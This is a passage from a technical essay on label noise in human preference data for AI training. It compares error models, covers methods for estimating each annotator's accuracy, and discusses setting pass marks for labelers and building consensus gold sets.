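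A shortfall can also occur without bias. If researchers judge posts about technical problems well and labelers judge posts about relationships well, each group will agree with itself on the posts it understands, but the two groups will agree with each other less than the model predicts. A team could check for this by computing the three agreement rates separately for each kind of post.

### Clear cases and coin flips

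People are clearly more accurate on some comparisons than on others, contrary to the assumption of equal accuracy. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Under the independent-error model, they would be right 77% of the time on the hardest and 89% on the easiest (own arithmetic). Voters in that project's data also split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries. An even split among 22 voters would occur about once in 3,000 pairs if each voter had an 83% chance of picking the better summary, but about once in six if they were flipping coins (own arithmetic).

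*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) proposes a model in which every item is either easy or hard. Annotators always agree on the easy items and flip coins independently on the hard ones. When the categories are equally common among easy and hard items, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy.

Under this model, 46% of the 2020 researchers' comparisons were clear and 54% were coin flips. The researchers would agree on all of the clear ones and half of the others, which is 46% + 27% = 73% (own arithmetic). The independent-error model, with every researcher right 84% of the time on every comparison, also gives 73%. We can't distinguish the two situations from the agreement rate, but they would have very different implications for the gold labels.

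| | Everyone errs independently | Clear cases and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| What one researcher's gold labels are like | 16% are wrong | 54% are arbitrary |
| What the labels that two researchers agree on are like | 3.5% are wrong | 37% are arbitrary |
| Best possible score against one researcher | 84% | 73% |

(All figures are own arithmetic.)

The last row is based on how often a flawless labeler would match a researcher. If researchers err independently, she matches whenever the researcher is right, which is 84% of the time. If researchers' labels on hard comparisons are coin flips, she matches on the 46% of comparisons that are clear and on only half of the rest, since skill can't help her predict a coin flip, for a total of 73%.

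The middle row is perhaps more worrying, since a team might reasonably trust a label that two researchers chose independently. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example in which two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8, which many teams would regard as a sign of excellent data. About 800 of the items are easy, so about 100 of the 900 agreements, or 11%, are due to luck. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be as high as 13.8% at 95% confidence.

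Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call their model a simplification. Items may have several degrees of difficulty, and people also make mistakes on easy ones. In the model's favor, they report that annotators retracted some of their metaphor markings when asked to revisit them after four to eight weeks. Deciding the same doubtful case differently on two occasions is quite like flipping a coin.

The truth about the 2020 comparisons probably lies somewhere in between, and the best possible score is between 73% and 84% (own arithmetic). For any comparison, let a be the researchers' rescaled accuracy, counting the summary most of them would choose as right, so that a is 0 if they are evenly divided and 1 if they are unanimous. The chance-corrected agreement between two researchers is the average of a² over all comparisons, here 0.46. A labeler gets the best possible score by always picking the researchers'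 favorite, and that score, corrected for chance, is the average of a. Since a is never above 1, its average is at least the average of a², and by a standard inequality it is at most the square root of that average. The average of a is therefore between 0.46 and 0.68, which converts to the 73% to 84% range.

The two models are thus the extreme cases, at least if researchers judge independently and are interchangeable. The labelers' actual 77% falls inside the range, 4 points above the lower limit, but the researchers' own rate is too uncertain for that gap to rule out coin flips.

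To narrow the range, a team needs several judgments of the same comparisons. If errors are independent and equally likely on every comparison, votes should divide about 84 to 16 on nearly all of them. If the coin-flip model is right, votes should be unanimous on some comparisons and divide about evenly on the others. The team can also test the models by measuring how much a majority vote improves on one person's label. The three-rate check doesn't help, because groups that flip coins on the same hard comparisons can pass it too.

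### Estimating each person's errors

So far, we have assumed that researchers are all as accurate as each other, and that labelers are too. With at least three people, a team can drop this assumption and estimate each person's accuracy separately. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that two fallible observers aren't enough to estimate how often each is wrong, but three independent ones are. It gives the example of three radiologists who evaluated the same patients.

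The reason is easiest to see with two options. Three people form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. If A₁₂ is the chance-corrected agreement between the first and second persons, and so on, the first person's rescaled accuracy is

√(A₁₂ × A₁₃ / A₂₃)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 80% of comparisons, Ana and Cara on 75%, and Ben and Cara on 70%. Corrected for chance, these rates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Ana's rescaled accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4) = 0.87, so she is right about 93% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for Ben and 79% for Cara. Ana has the highest estimated accuracy because Ben and Cara each agree with her more often than they agree with each other.

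Romney and colleagues tested this kind of inference on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students a true-or-false quiz of 40 general-knowledge questions, then estimated each student's competence only from how often the students' answers matched. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the real answer key, but were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.49. A smaller test with only four students, two of whom did poorly on the quiz, still recovered 37 of the 40 correct answers.

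The quiz questions, however, had correct answers that didn't depend on what the students thought. Romney and colleagues caution that their method is for shared beliefs, not idiosyncratic preferences, and a preference between two summaries may be partly a shared belief and partly idiosyncratic. To test whether the method applies, they recommend correcting the table of agreement between each pair of people for guessing, then checking whether a single underlying factor accounts for nearly all of the pattern. In the quiz, the largest factor was over five times the size of the next. If labelers had one standard and researchers another, a second large factor would probably show up.

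The method dataset builders know best is older. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patients' records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Its model gives each observer a table of probabilities instead of a single accuracy, so it can represent an observer who often mistakes mild symptoms for severe ones but rarely does the reverse.

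Scoring the observers requires the right answers, but working out those answers requires the observers' scores. The algorithm therefore repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing. It uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer to each question, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate everyone's error rates, according to the documentation for Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a software tool for combining labels. A team can start by treating the majority's choice as correct.

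As an example of the first step, suppose three researchers judge the dog post, and the current estimates are that the first is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 65% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of A are (0.90/0.10) × (0.35/0.65)² = 2.6, or a probability of 72% (own arithmetic), so the first researcher's judgment outweighs the other two.

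For preference comparisons, an error table can reveal a labeler's bias only if its categories capture that bias. If the categories are just "left" and "right" and the summaries are shuffled at random, a labeler who favors copied text will look like someone who makes random mistakes. If the team instead records which summary copies more, the table can show that she errs mostly in one direction. The team therefore has to suspect the bias already to know which categories to use.

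Dawid and Skene's approach still assumes that observers err independently given the true answer, and its basic form does not account for differences in difficulty between items. Near-tied comparisons violate these assumptions. Researchers who guess on them will appear error-prone on all comparisons.

When only two people or tests are available, a different approach uses two groups of cases. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) evaluated a new skin test for tuberculosis, the Tine test, against the standard Mantoux test, which also made mistakes. It used the results of both tests for 555 people in a school district, where few had the disease, and 1,322 people at a sanatorium, where most did.

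Each of the two tests has two error rates, one for missing the disease and one for finding it in healthy people. Adding the unknown share of diseased people in each of the two groups makes six unknowns. Each group has four possible combinations of test results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so it provides three independent numbers. The two groups together provide six, just enough to solve for all the unknowns.

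Hui and Walter estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study had used bacterial cultures to confirm tuberculosis in 362 patients, and found that the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%. The close match is reassuring, but the check wasn't wholly independent, because Hui and Walter's sanatorium data came from the same study.

A labeling team could try this by having one researcher and one labeler compare human-written summaries with a model's in two batches. One batch would use a weak model, so that the human-written summary was usually better, and the other would use a strong model. However, the approach assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests (2005)* notes. A weak model's summaries are easier to judge, so this assumption would almost certainly fail. With six numbers and six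 unknowns, the team would have no data left over to detect the failure.

The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped and each test is wrong as often as it was right in the first solution. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. The independent-error model also has two solutions, since researchers who are each right 16% of the time would agree with each other as often as researchers who are each right 84% of the time.

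### Errors that everyone shares

Romney and colleagues' method inferred the wrong answer to one quiz question, even from all 41 students' answers. The question was whether the star of *Spartacus* has the last name Burton. He doesn't, but most of the students thought he did, so the method counted them as knowledgeable and the others as mistaken. Romney and colleagues concede that they "can never guard against such errors completely".

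Torrance (1994) found that when only some observers in a group make related mistakes, methods of this kind usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate those of any independent observers. The accuracies below show how large this effect could be in the 2019 project. They are what Romney and colleagues' equations would give for a panel of three, using the project's published agreement rates (own arithmetic). Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

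| Task | Panel | Researchers right | Labelers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Two researchers, one labeler | 78% | 52% |
| Sentiment | One researcher, two labelers | 71% | 56% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers, one labeler | 77% | 44% |
| Reddit summaries | One researcher, two labelers | 50% | 65% |

Researchers are estimated to be more accurate on sentiment whichever group has the majority, but on summaries the estimate always favors the larger group. Most annotation projects have many more labelers than researchers, so a team that pooled everyone's answers and ran such a method could replace the researchers' standard with the labelers' habit of looking for copied text. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, estimates the errors in a dataset from agreement between annotators, then uses those estimates in training a model. Any such procedure will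 pass a shared bias on to the model if it treats the shared errors as correct labels.

Comparing groups can reveal a bias that only one group has, but not a mistake that researchers and labelers all make. Suppose the whole team prefers summaries that mention deadlines, has trained its labelers to prefer them too, and is wrong about what readers need on 10% of comparisons. Everyone would make the same choices if the team were right about those comparisons, so every agreement rate, error table and estimated accuracy would be the same too. No calculation that uses only their choices can distinguish the two cases.

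The 84% for OpenAI's researchers therefore estimates how often they pick the answer that counts as right in the model, which in practice is the one panel members tend to choose. If that answer were the worse summary in 10% of comparisons, the researchers would pick the better summary only 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 16% = 77% of the time (own arithmetic), but would still agree with each other 73% of the time.

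None of this matters if a team has stipulated that summaries should mention deadlines. But to find out which summary informs readers better, the team has to test readers who haven't seen the post. Testing even a few dozen comparisons this way would let the team estimate the researchers' error rate without relying on their agreement with anyone.

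## Setting a pass mark when the gold labels contain errors

Most teams won't test their gold labels on readers before they start hiring, but they still have to set a pass mark for how often an applicant must match the researchers. If they don't allow for errors in their own labels, they will turn away good labelers.

### Two published pass marks

OpenAI chose about 40 labelers for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, partly by their agreement with its researchers. The researchers flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and responses, then checked how often applicants flagged the same text. They also had applicants rank several responses to a prompt and compared these rankings with their own. The cutoff for both tasks was 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the cutoff for these was a score of 6 out of 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which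 they could recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI called its cutoffs soft and made the final choice by judgment, so an applicant who scored slightly below a cutoff could still be chosen.

Meta set a stricter pass mark for annotators working on Llama 2, its family of language models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a 31-question test in which applicants graded some responses and ranked others. To pass, they had to match team members' preferences on at least 27 questions (87%). A separate 42-question test required 80% agreement.

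### Who would pass

An applicant with a fixed chance of matching each gold label will score higher on some tests than on others by chance. The table shows how often applicants would match at least 75 of 100 labels or at least 27 of 31, if matches on different questions are independent (own arithmetic).

| True rate of matching the gold labels | Gets 75 of 100 | Gets 27 of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2% | under 1% |
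| 73% | 37% | 5% |
| 77% | 73% | 13% |
| 84% | 99% | 43% |
| 90% | over 99% | 81% |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time in 2020. If one of them had taken a 100-item test scored against a colleague's labels, she would have reached 75% a little over one time in three and Meta's pass mark about one time in twenty.

These figures assume test questions as hard as the 2020 comparisons, and the real tests may have been easier. Meta's test also included grading questions, on which people may agree more or less often. But a researcher has to match the gold labels about 85% of the time to have even odds of getting at least 27 out of 31 right (own arithmetic). A pass mark that high makes sense only if the team has chosen questions on which its researchers rarely disagree.

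OpenAI's test comparisons were probably easier than the real work. The labelers it hired for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the average labeler would have missed the 75% cutoff if a colleague's choices had been the gold labels. An easy test can show who reads carefully, but it's less informative about how someone judges close comparisons. Labelers' agreement with researchers in the 2020 project ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

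### Good labelers who fail

Suppose one researcher sets the gold labels and is right 84% of the time, the independent-error estimate for 2020. A labeler then has to be more accurate than the researcher, right 87% of the time, to average 75% on the test. Even a labeler who was always right would match only 84% of the gold labels, so nobody could average 27 out of 31, or 87% (own arithmetic).

Errors in the gold labels also make good and bad labelers look more alike. With perfect gold labels, a labeler who is right 90% of the time scores 15 points more than one who is right 75%. With this researcher's labels, the gap shrinks to about 10 points (77% versus 67%), and the team would need about three times as many test items to tell the two labelers apart with the same confidence (own arithmetic).

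A good labeler who passes may still learn the wrong lessons from feedback. Over 1,000 comparisons, the labeler who is right 90% of the time would get about 229 corrections, and in about 145 of them she would have been right and the researcher wrong (own arithmetic). A conscientious labeler will try to learn from all of them. OpenAI checked for gradual changes in its labelers' standards by including comparisons between a model's summary and a human-written one in most batches and tracking how often labelers preferred each kind. The rate stayed fairly constant. This check could reveal a change during the project, but not one that had already happened in training.

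### Labelers who share the researcher's quirks

When gold labels contain errors, a test based on them favors labelers who make the same errors as the researcher. Suppose two labelers are each right 84% of the time, as is the researcher. The first makes her mistakes independently of the researcher. The second, like the researcher, overrates summaries that mention deadlines, and half of her mistakes are also the researcher's. The first matches 73% of the gold labels and the second matches 84%. On a 100-item test with a 75% pass mark, the first passes 37% of the time and the second 99% of the time. Even a labeler who is right 90% of the time passes only 73% of the time if she makes her mistakes independently (own arithmetic).

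After a few rounds of hiring, the remaining labelers will often agree with the researcher. The team may have selected people who make the same mistakes as the researcher, so this agreement doesn't show that the gold labels are right.

### What filtering did in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether stricter standards improved their reward models. Labels below the confidence level set to give 80% agreement with the researchers helped less than confident labels, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help either. In general, filtering the data made the reward models less accurate.

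We would expect this if the mistakes in the weaker labels were mostly independent. A label that is right 65% of the time pushes the reward model in the right direction almost twice as often as in the wrong one. Most comparisons also had only one label, so removing it meant losing the comparison.

Screening may still be worthwhile despite this result, because OpenAI had already screened its labelers and the researchers were mostly choosing between decent labelers and better ones. We also can't tell whether the workers with poorer agreement were good labelers, or whether they were worse but excluding them lost too much data to justify the gain in quality. Extra data wouldn't cancel out a mistake that many labelers share, such as the apparent preference for copied text in 2019. But for labels that will train a reward model, a pass mark slightly too low is probably better than one slightly too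 high.

### Giving a researcher the same test

A score of 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how a competent person would do on the same test. The simplest way to find out is to leave one researcher out of setting the gold labels, then have her take the test under the same conditions as the applicants. If she scores 73%, the team has no good reason to reject an applicant for the same score.

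Suppose the test has 200 comparisons and a 75% pass mark. The held-out researcher matches 146 gold labels (73%) and an applicant matches 140 (70%), so both would fail. Both match the gold label on 116 comparisons and both miss it on 30. Of the other 54, the researcher alone matches 30 and the applicant alone matches 24. The applicant is therefore 3 points behind, with a standard error of about √54 / 200, or 3.7 points. The 95% range runs from 10 points worse than the researcher to 4 points better (own arithmetic), so this test gives little reason to think the applicant is the poorer judge.

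Each applicant's score also needs a range. An applicant who gets 26 out of 31, one short of Meta's mark, could plausibly have a true rate from 67% to 93% (own arithmetic). The team could accept applicants whose whole range is above the mark, reject those whose whole range is below it, and give the rest more comparisons to label.

The held-out researcher may have quirks, so the team can hold out each researcher in turn, which is the idea behind the alternative annotator test.

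### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. The paper recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and says the annotators can be researchers with experience of the task. A team can therefore use its own researchers as the annotators and test an applicant in place of the AI judge.

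Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara from the earlier example and an applicant have each judged the same 200 comparisons. The team first leaves out Ana. For each comparison, it calculates the share of the remaining researchers who agreed with the applicant and the share who agreed with Ana. Whichever of the two has the larger share wins the comparison, and if the shares are equal, both win.

When Ben and Cara disagree, Ana and the applicant each match exactly one of them, so they tie, and neither loses points for failing to predict how a close comparison will go. Ben and Cara agree on 140 of the 200 comparisons (70%), so only those can separate Ana from the applicant. Suppose only Ana matches them on 15 of these and only the applicant does on 9. Ana then wins or ties 191 of the 200 comparisons (95.5%), and the applicant wins or ties 185 (92.5%).

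The applicant passes against Ana if

applicant's rate > Ana's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin, where ε is an allowance that the team chooses in advance. The applicant is 3 points behind, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. That is good enough to pass if ε is 0.10, but not if it is 0.05 (own arithmetic). The team then does the same with Ben left out and with Cara left out, and corrects for having run three tests. The applicant passes overall if she passes against at least half of the researchers, which here means two of the three.

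Calderon and colleagues include the allowance because AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. They suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Labelers also cost less than researchers, so some allowance seems fair. Without one, an applicant exactly as good as the researchers would nearly always fail, because she would have to be significantly better than them to pass.

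When researchers seldom agree, a generous allowance can let an applicant pass by guessing. Suppose two options are equally common and three researchers all agree with each other equally often. An applicant who flips coins will then trail the excluded researcher by half of the researchers' kappa (own arithmetic). That is 23 points for the 2020 researchers, whose kappa was 0.46, but only about 12 points for Peng and colleagues' designers, whose kappa was 0.25. An allowance of 0.2, or 20 points, would therefore let a coin flipper pass a test based on the designers' labels if it had enough items. When agreement is low, Calderon and colleagues advise an allowance below 0.1 and more items.

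They tested six language models on ten datasets, including MT-Bench, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and agreed 66% of the time. With simple prompts, none of the models passed on MT-Bench, although the best matched the majority's choice 68% of the time. Most of these comparisons had only two expert judgments, so leaving out one expert left only one to compare against. The models may have failed partly because there was too little data, and an applicant could fail for the same reason.

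If only one researcher has labeled the test items, the team can check whether the applicant matches that researcher as often as the current labelers do, but this treats the researcher's choices as correct.

### When different researchers label different items

Many teams can't get the same three researchers to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a version of the test that needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't depend on who gave them. The test draws three labels for each item, replaces one at random with the candidate's, and measures how much chance-corrected agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The candidate passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, any loss of agreement is smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus the humans' chance-corrected agreement.

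For OpenAI's 2020 researchers, the disagreement would be 0.54 and the largest acceptable loss 0.054. A labeler whose true agreement with the researchers was about 69% would be at that limit (own arithmetic), and would need somewhat higher agreement to pass reliably. That 69% is 4 points below the researchers' agreement with each other and 6 points below the InstructGPT cutoff.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. Candidates who were more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200, while less accurate candidates passed less than 5% of the time. A simulated candidate was an annotator with a given error rate, so the results should apply to both people and AI judges. However, the main simulations had four possible labels, and tasks with only two need more items. The test also did well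 on photographs with known labels. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when chance-corrected agreement among humans is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below this threshold. The 2020 researchers would meet it easily, but Peng and colleagues' designers would barely do so.

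Neither version of the test can detect a bias that all the researchers share, and both are likely to fail applicants who share a minority's standards. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different standards, one larger than the other. Applicants who followed the larger group often passed, but those who followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

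### Weighting the test items

OpenAI published one pair of summaries as an example of a hard comparison. The original post is by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, because her own mother left when she was 14. One summary says she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. The other says she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. If this pair were on a test, at least three of the seven would lose a point whichever summary was the gold label.

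A team could drop such items or give them less weight. One simple weight is the size of the majority minus the size of the minority, divided by the total number of researchers. With five researchers, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 1, a 4–1 vote 0.6 and a 3–2 vote 0.2. In an invented example, two labelers each match the majority on 78 of 100 comparisons.

| Researchers' vote | Comparisons | Weight | First labeler matches | Second labeler matches |
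|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 60 | 1 | 54 | 48 |
| 4–1 | 25 | 0.6 | 18 | 17 |
| 3–2 | 15 | 0.2 | 6 | 13 |

The first labeler's weighted score is 85% and the second's is 78% (own arithmetic). The second did better on the close calls but missed twice as many of the clear cases, where a mismatch is better evidence of a mistake. Averaging a labeler's agreement with each of the five researchers ranks the two in the same order, so a team can use that method instead if it's easier to explain.

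### When good labelers reject the gold label

If several good labelers reject the same gold label, the team should look at it again. Under the independent-error estimates for 2020, one labeler's rejection means a 63% chance that the gold label is wrong. The chance rises to 94% if two out of two reject it and 99% if three out of three do (own arithmetic). These chances would be lower if the labelers shared a bias. If the comparison is nearly tied, three labelers may also reject the gold label by luck. The label isn't exactly wrong then, but the item is still a bad one for a test.

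The team has to identify the good labelers from their scores on other items. Otherwise, rejecting a faulty gold label would lower a labeler's score and make her objection count for less. The team should also read the labelers' reasons before changing a gold label, since the 2019 labelers might well have agreed in rejecting a good summary because it didn't copy the post. OpenAI's 2020 labeling website let labelers explain a decision or raise a concern about a question.

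If the team reviewed only the gold labels that labelers reject, the gold labels would gradually move toward the labelers' views, because the team would never find errors that researchers and labelers both make. It should therefore also review a random sample of gold labels that nobody has challenged. When it changes a gold label, it should rescore everyone who has taken the test, including rejected applicants.

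## Building a gold set from several researchers

A team can catch many faulty gold labels before any applicant sees them by having several researchers label each item independently. Combining their answers gives a consensus gold set. The team has to decide which items to include, how many researchers should label each one, how to combine their answers, and what to do when they disagree.

### Choosing the items

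The gold items should resemble the work that labelers will do. In the data behind OpenAI's final 2020 reward models, about 44% of the comparisons included a human-written summary, and about 41% were between two summaries by the same model (own arithmetic from the counts published by Stiennon and colleagues). Researchers agreed most often when one of the summaries was human-written, so a gold set of only those comparisons would have been easier than the real work.

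A gold set that copies the real proportions can have too few of the hardest items. About 13% of the 2020 comparisons were between two summaries by a single model trained with reinforcement learning, the kind on which researchers agreed least. A gold set of 100 items in the same proportions would have about 13 of these, and a labeler's score on 13 items has a standard error of about 13 percentage points (own arithmetic). The team could include 50 such items instead and give each one less weight in the overall score.

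### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three researchers label each item and the team takes the majority's choice. If each researcher is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For the 2020 researchers, whose estimated accuracy was 84%, a majority of three would be right 93% of the time (59% for all three being right plus 34% for exactly two), and a majority of five would be right 97% of the time (own arithmetic). Two researchers are no more accurate than one, because the team still has to choose between them when they disagree, but the second label shows which items are in dispute.

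Most of the benefit comes from items on which all three researchers agree, where the label is right 99% of the time. A 2–1 majority is right only 84% of the time, the same as one researcher working alone, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two (own arithmetic). If two researchers pick A for the dog post and the third picks B, A is therefore no more trustworthy as a gold label than if one researcher had picked it alone. If the researchers differ in accuracy, a method such as Dawid and Skene's can weight their votes.

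Under the coin-flip model, a majority vote doesn't improve the labels. Everyone already agrees on the clear comparisons, and on the others, the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that majority voting helps most when people are equally accurate on every item. The more their accuracy varies from item to item, the smaller the gain in label quality can be.

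Voting also reinforces mistakes that researchers share. In the earlier example of a team misled by its fondness for deadlines on 10% of comparisons, taking the majority vote of three researchers raises overall accuracy from 77% to 84%. But on the misleading comparisons, the majority is right only 7% of the time, compared with 16% for one researcher, so adding more researchers could never raise overall accuracy above 90% (own arithmetic).

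### A test on the 2020 data

A result from Stiennon and colleagues helps show which model is more accurate. On the part of the training data that enough labelers had labeled in common, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labelers agreed with them 77%.

Labelers also agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data. Under the independent-error model, these rates imply that labelers and researchers were each right 83% of the time. A majority of three labelers would then be right 92% of the time and match a researcher on 78% of comparisons. Under the coin-flip model, the majority would match a researcher 72% of the time, the same as a single labeler (own arithmetic). The observed 77% is much closer to the independent-error model's 78%, so much of the labelers' disagreement seems to have been noise that averages out.

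The share of comparisons that are coin flips is hard to estimate, because Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%. Suppose people are equally accurate on all the other comparisons. A rise from 72% to 77% would then mean that about 19% of comparisons are coin flips. If the true figure were 75% instead of 77%, the share would be about 40% (own arithmetic).

The result also doesn't show that the outvoted labelers were wrong. If 83% of people prefer summary A and 17% prefer B, a majority of three will pick A more often than one person does, and so match the researchers more often, even though nobody has made a mistake. The test does suggest that in many disputed comparisons one summary was the favorite, and that labelers and researchers tended to share that preference.

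Finally, the votes came from labelers. Researchers may disagree for different reasons, such as firm and opposing views about deadlines, so a team should check whether researchers' disagreements also average out before assuming that they do.

### Why the check needs five researchers

It is tempting to check by having three researchers label the same items and counting how often they are unanimous. But when there are only two options, this count contains no new information. Every item ends 3–0, in which case all three pairs of researchers agree, or 2–1, in which case one pair out of three does. If U is the share of unanimous items, the average agreement rate between two researchers is

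A = U + (1 − U)/3

which gives U = (3A − 1)/2. With 73% agreement, about 60% of items will be unanimous whatever the cause of the disagreement (own arithmetic).

Five researchers can distinguish the two models. If two researchers agree 73% of the time, their votes should split as follows (own arithmetic).

| Vote | Everyone errs independently | Clear cases and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
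| 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

The best indication of whether researchers' errors are independent is how often one of five dissents alone, which is more than twice as common if they are. To have an 80% chance of telling the models apart, a team would need about 30 items if it counted 4–1 votes and roughly 300 if it counted 5–0 votes (own arithmetic). Before building the whole gold set, the team could therefore have five researchers label a few dozen items to see whether majority voting is likely to be worth the expense.

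### Keeping only unanimous items

Some teams drop every item on which their researchers disagree. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *BenchPreS*, for a benchmark that tests whether chatbots ignore a remembered preference when it doesn't suit the situation. For example, a user who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat shouldn't get them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Three of the paper's authors independently judged whether each preference suited each situation, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

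The researchers were unanimous on 94.3% of the cases, so the filter removed only 5.7%. Even if every disagreement came from random guessing, chance would account for only about 2% of the unanimous labels (own arithmetic).

With three researchers, the same filter would remove a much larger share of the 2020 summary comparisons, about 40%. If researchers err independently, fewer than 1% of the remaining labels would be wrong. But if the coin-flip model is right, all three researchers would have guessed and happened to agree on 23% of the remaining items (own arithmetic), and the team could not identify those items from the votes.

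Filtering can also make labelers look better than they are, because it leaves fewer of the comparisons that people find difficult. Under the coin-flip model, an average labeler would match one researcher's gold labels on 73% of all comparisons, and the unanimous labels on 89% of the comparisons left after filtering (own arithmetic). A team that filters its test should therefore not expect the same agreement on the real work, and should give the filtered test to a held-out researcher before choosing a pass mark.

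A team can also make a test easier before anyone votes. Yoon and colleagues started with 49 situations and kept the 39 on which annotators' judgments were relatively stable. They dropped, for example, negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. Removing a fifth of the situations may well have narrowed the benchmark more than the unanimity rule did.

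The narrowing suits what Yoon and colleagues wanted to find out. GPT-5.2 did best overall at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, yet applied 41% of the preferences it should have ignored. Doubtful gold labels are unlikely to explain that. But we can't infer how often GPT-5.2 would misjudge messages to ex-partners, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture informal or socially delicate situations.

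Unanimous items are also good for teaching. A new labeler can learn what the researchers want from a comparison on which they all agree, whereas a correction on a 2–1 item may only teach her what one of them would have said. To measure how well she labels, the team also needs the disputed items, whether or not it settles them by discussion.

### Keeping the votes

A team can instead keep every item and record how each researcher voted. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* shows why this is useful with two comments that raters judged toxic or not. Both comments have the same majority label, but the raters lean much more clearly toward "toxic" on one of them, which the majority label alone doesn't show. With the votes recorded, the team can still take the majority, drop split items or give them less weight later.

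Recorded votes also help when the team scores its own researchers. If pairs of researchers agree 73% of the time, a researcher will match a majority of three that includes her own vote about 87% of the time. That figure is inflated because her vote helps decide the majority. She would match a majority of three colleagues only 73% to 79% of the time, depending on which model is right (own arithmetic).

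Three votes give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide. If two of three researchers pick A, the estimated share who prefer A is 67%, with a standard error of 27 points (own arithmetic). In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how many labels per item a test needs. They simulated human labels based on five real datasets, and simulated two models, one that reproduced the spread of human answers and one that distorted it. Keeping the total number of labels fixed, they varied the number of items and the number of labels per item, and checked how reliably the test could tell the two models apart.

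For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models worked with 1,000 or fewer labels in total, but almost always with more than 10 per item. Scores that used the full spread of votes benefited most from extra labels. Few teams have ten researchers to spare, so such graded gold labels are probably more practical for a small set of important items.

The number of raters needed per item may be even higher because people carry their habits from one item to the next. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of chatbot safety ratings.

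Asking researchers how strongly they prefer a response takes fewer people, since one person can give a graded answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether such answers are informative. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators compared chatbot responses and rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They hid one annotator's judgment at a time and, whenever the others all preferred the same response, checked whether that annotator did too.

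The hidden annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average strength rating was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 judgments when it was higher. Strength ratings therefore predict what another annotator will choose, at least when the remaining annotators agree. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% figures don't mean everyone agreed throughout the dataset, and that their audit doesn't establish whether the ratings are calibrated measures of confidence.

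The audit is less informative about difficult comparisons because it includes few disputed ones, on which graded labels would be most useful. Its published counts imply that three annotators were unanimous on 2,349 of 2,467 comparisons, or 95% (own arithmetic), compared with about 60% for three OpenAI researchers. The comparisons may have been easy, or the dataset's makers may have removed disputed ones before release. If they removed comparisons with widely differing ratings, an annotator could disagree only where the others' preference was slight, and the filter would explain the 100% agreement on stronger preferences.

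A majority vote and an average of preference strengths can also favor different summaries. Suppose two researchers think summary A of the dog post is slightly better, and a third thinks B is much better. The majority picks A, but if we score the preferences as 1, 1 and −3, the average is negative and favors B. Before averaging strengths, the team would have to decide whether one strong preference should outweigh two mild ones. It should also check that each researcher means the same thing by "much better".

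### Spending 300 labels

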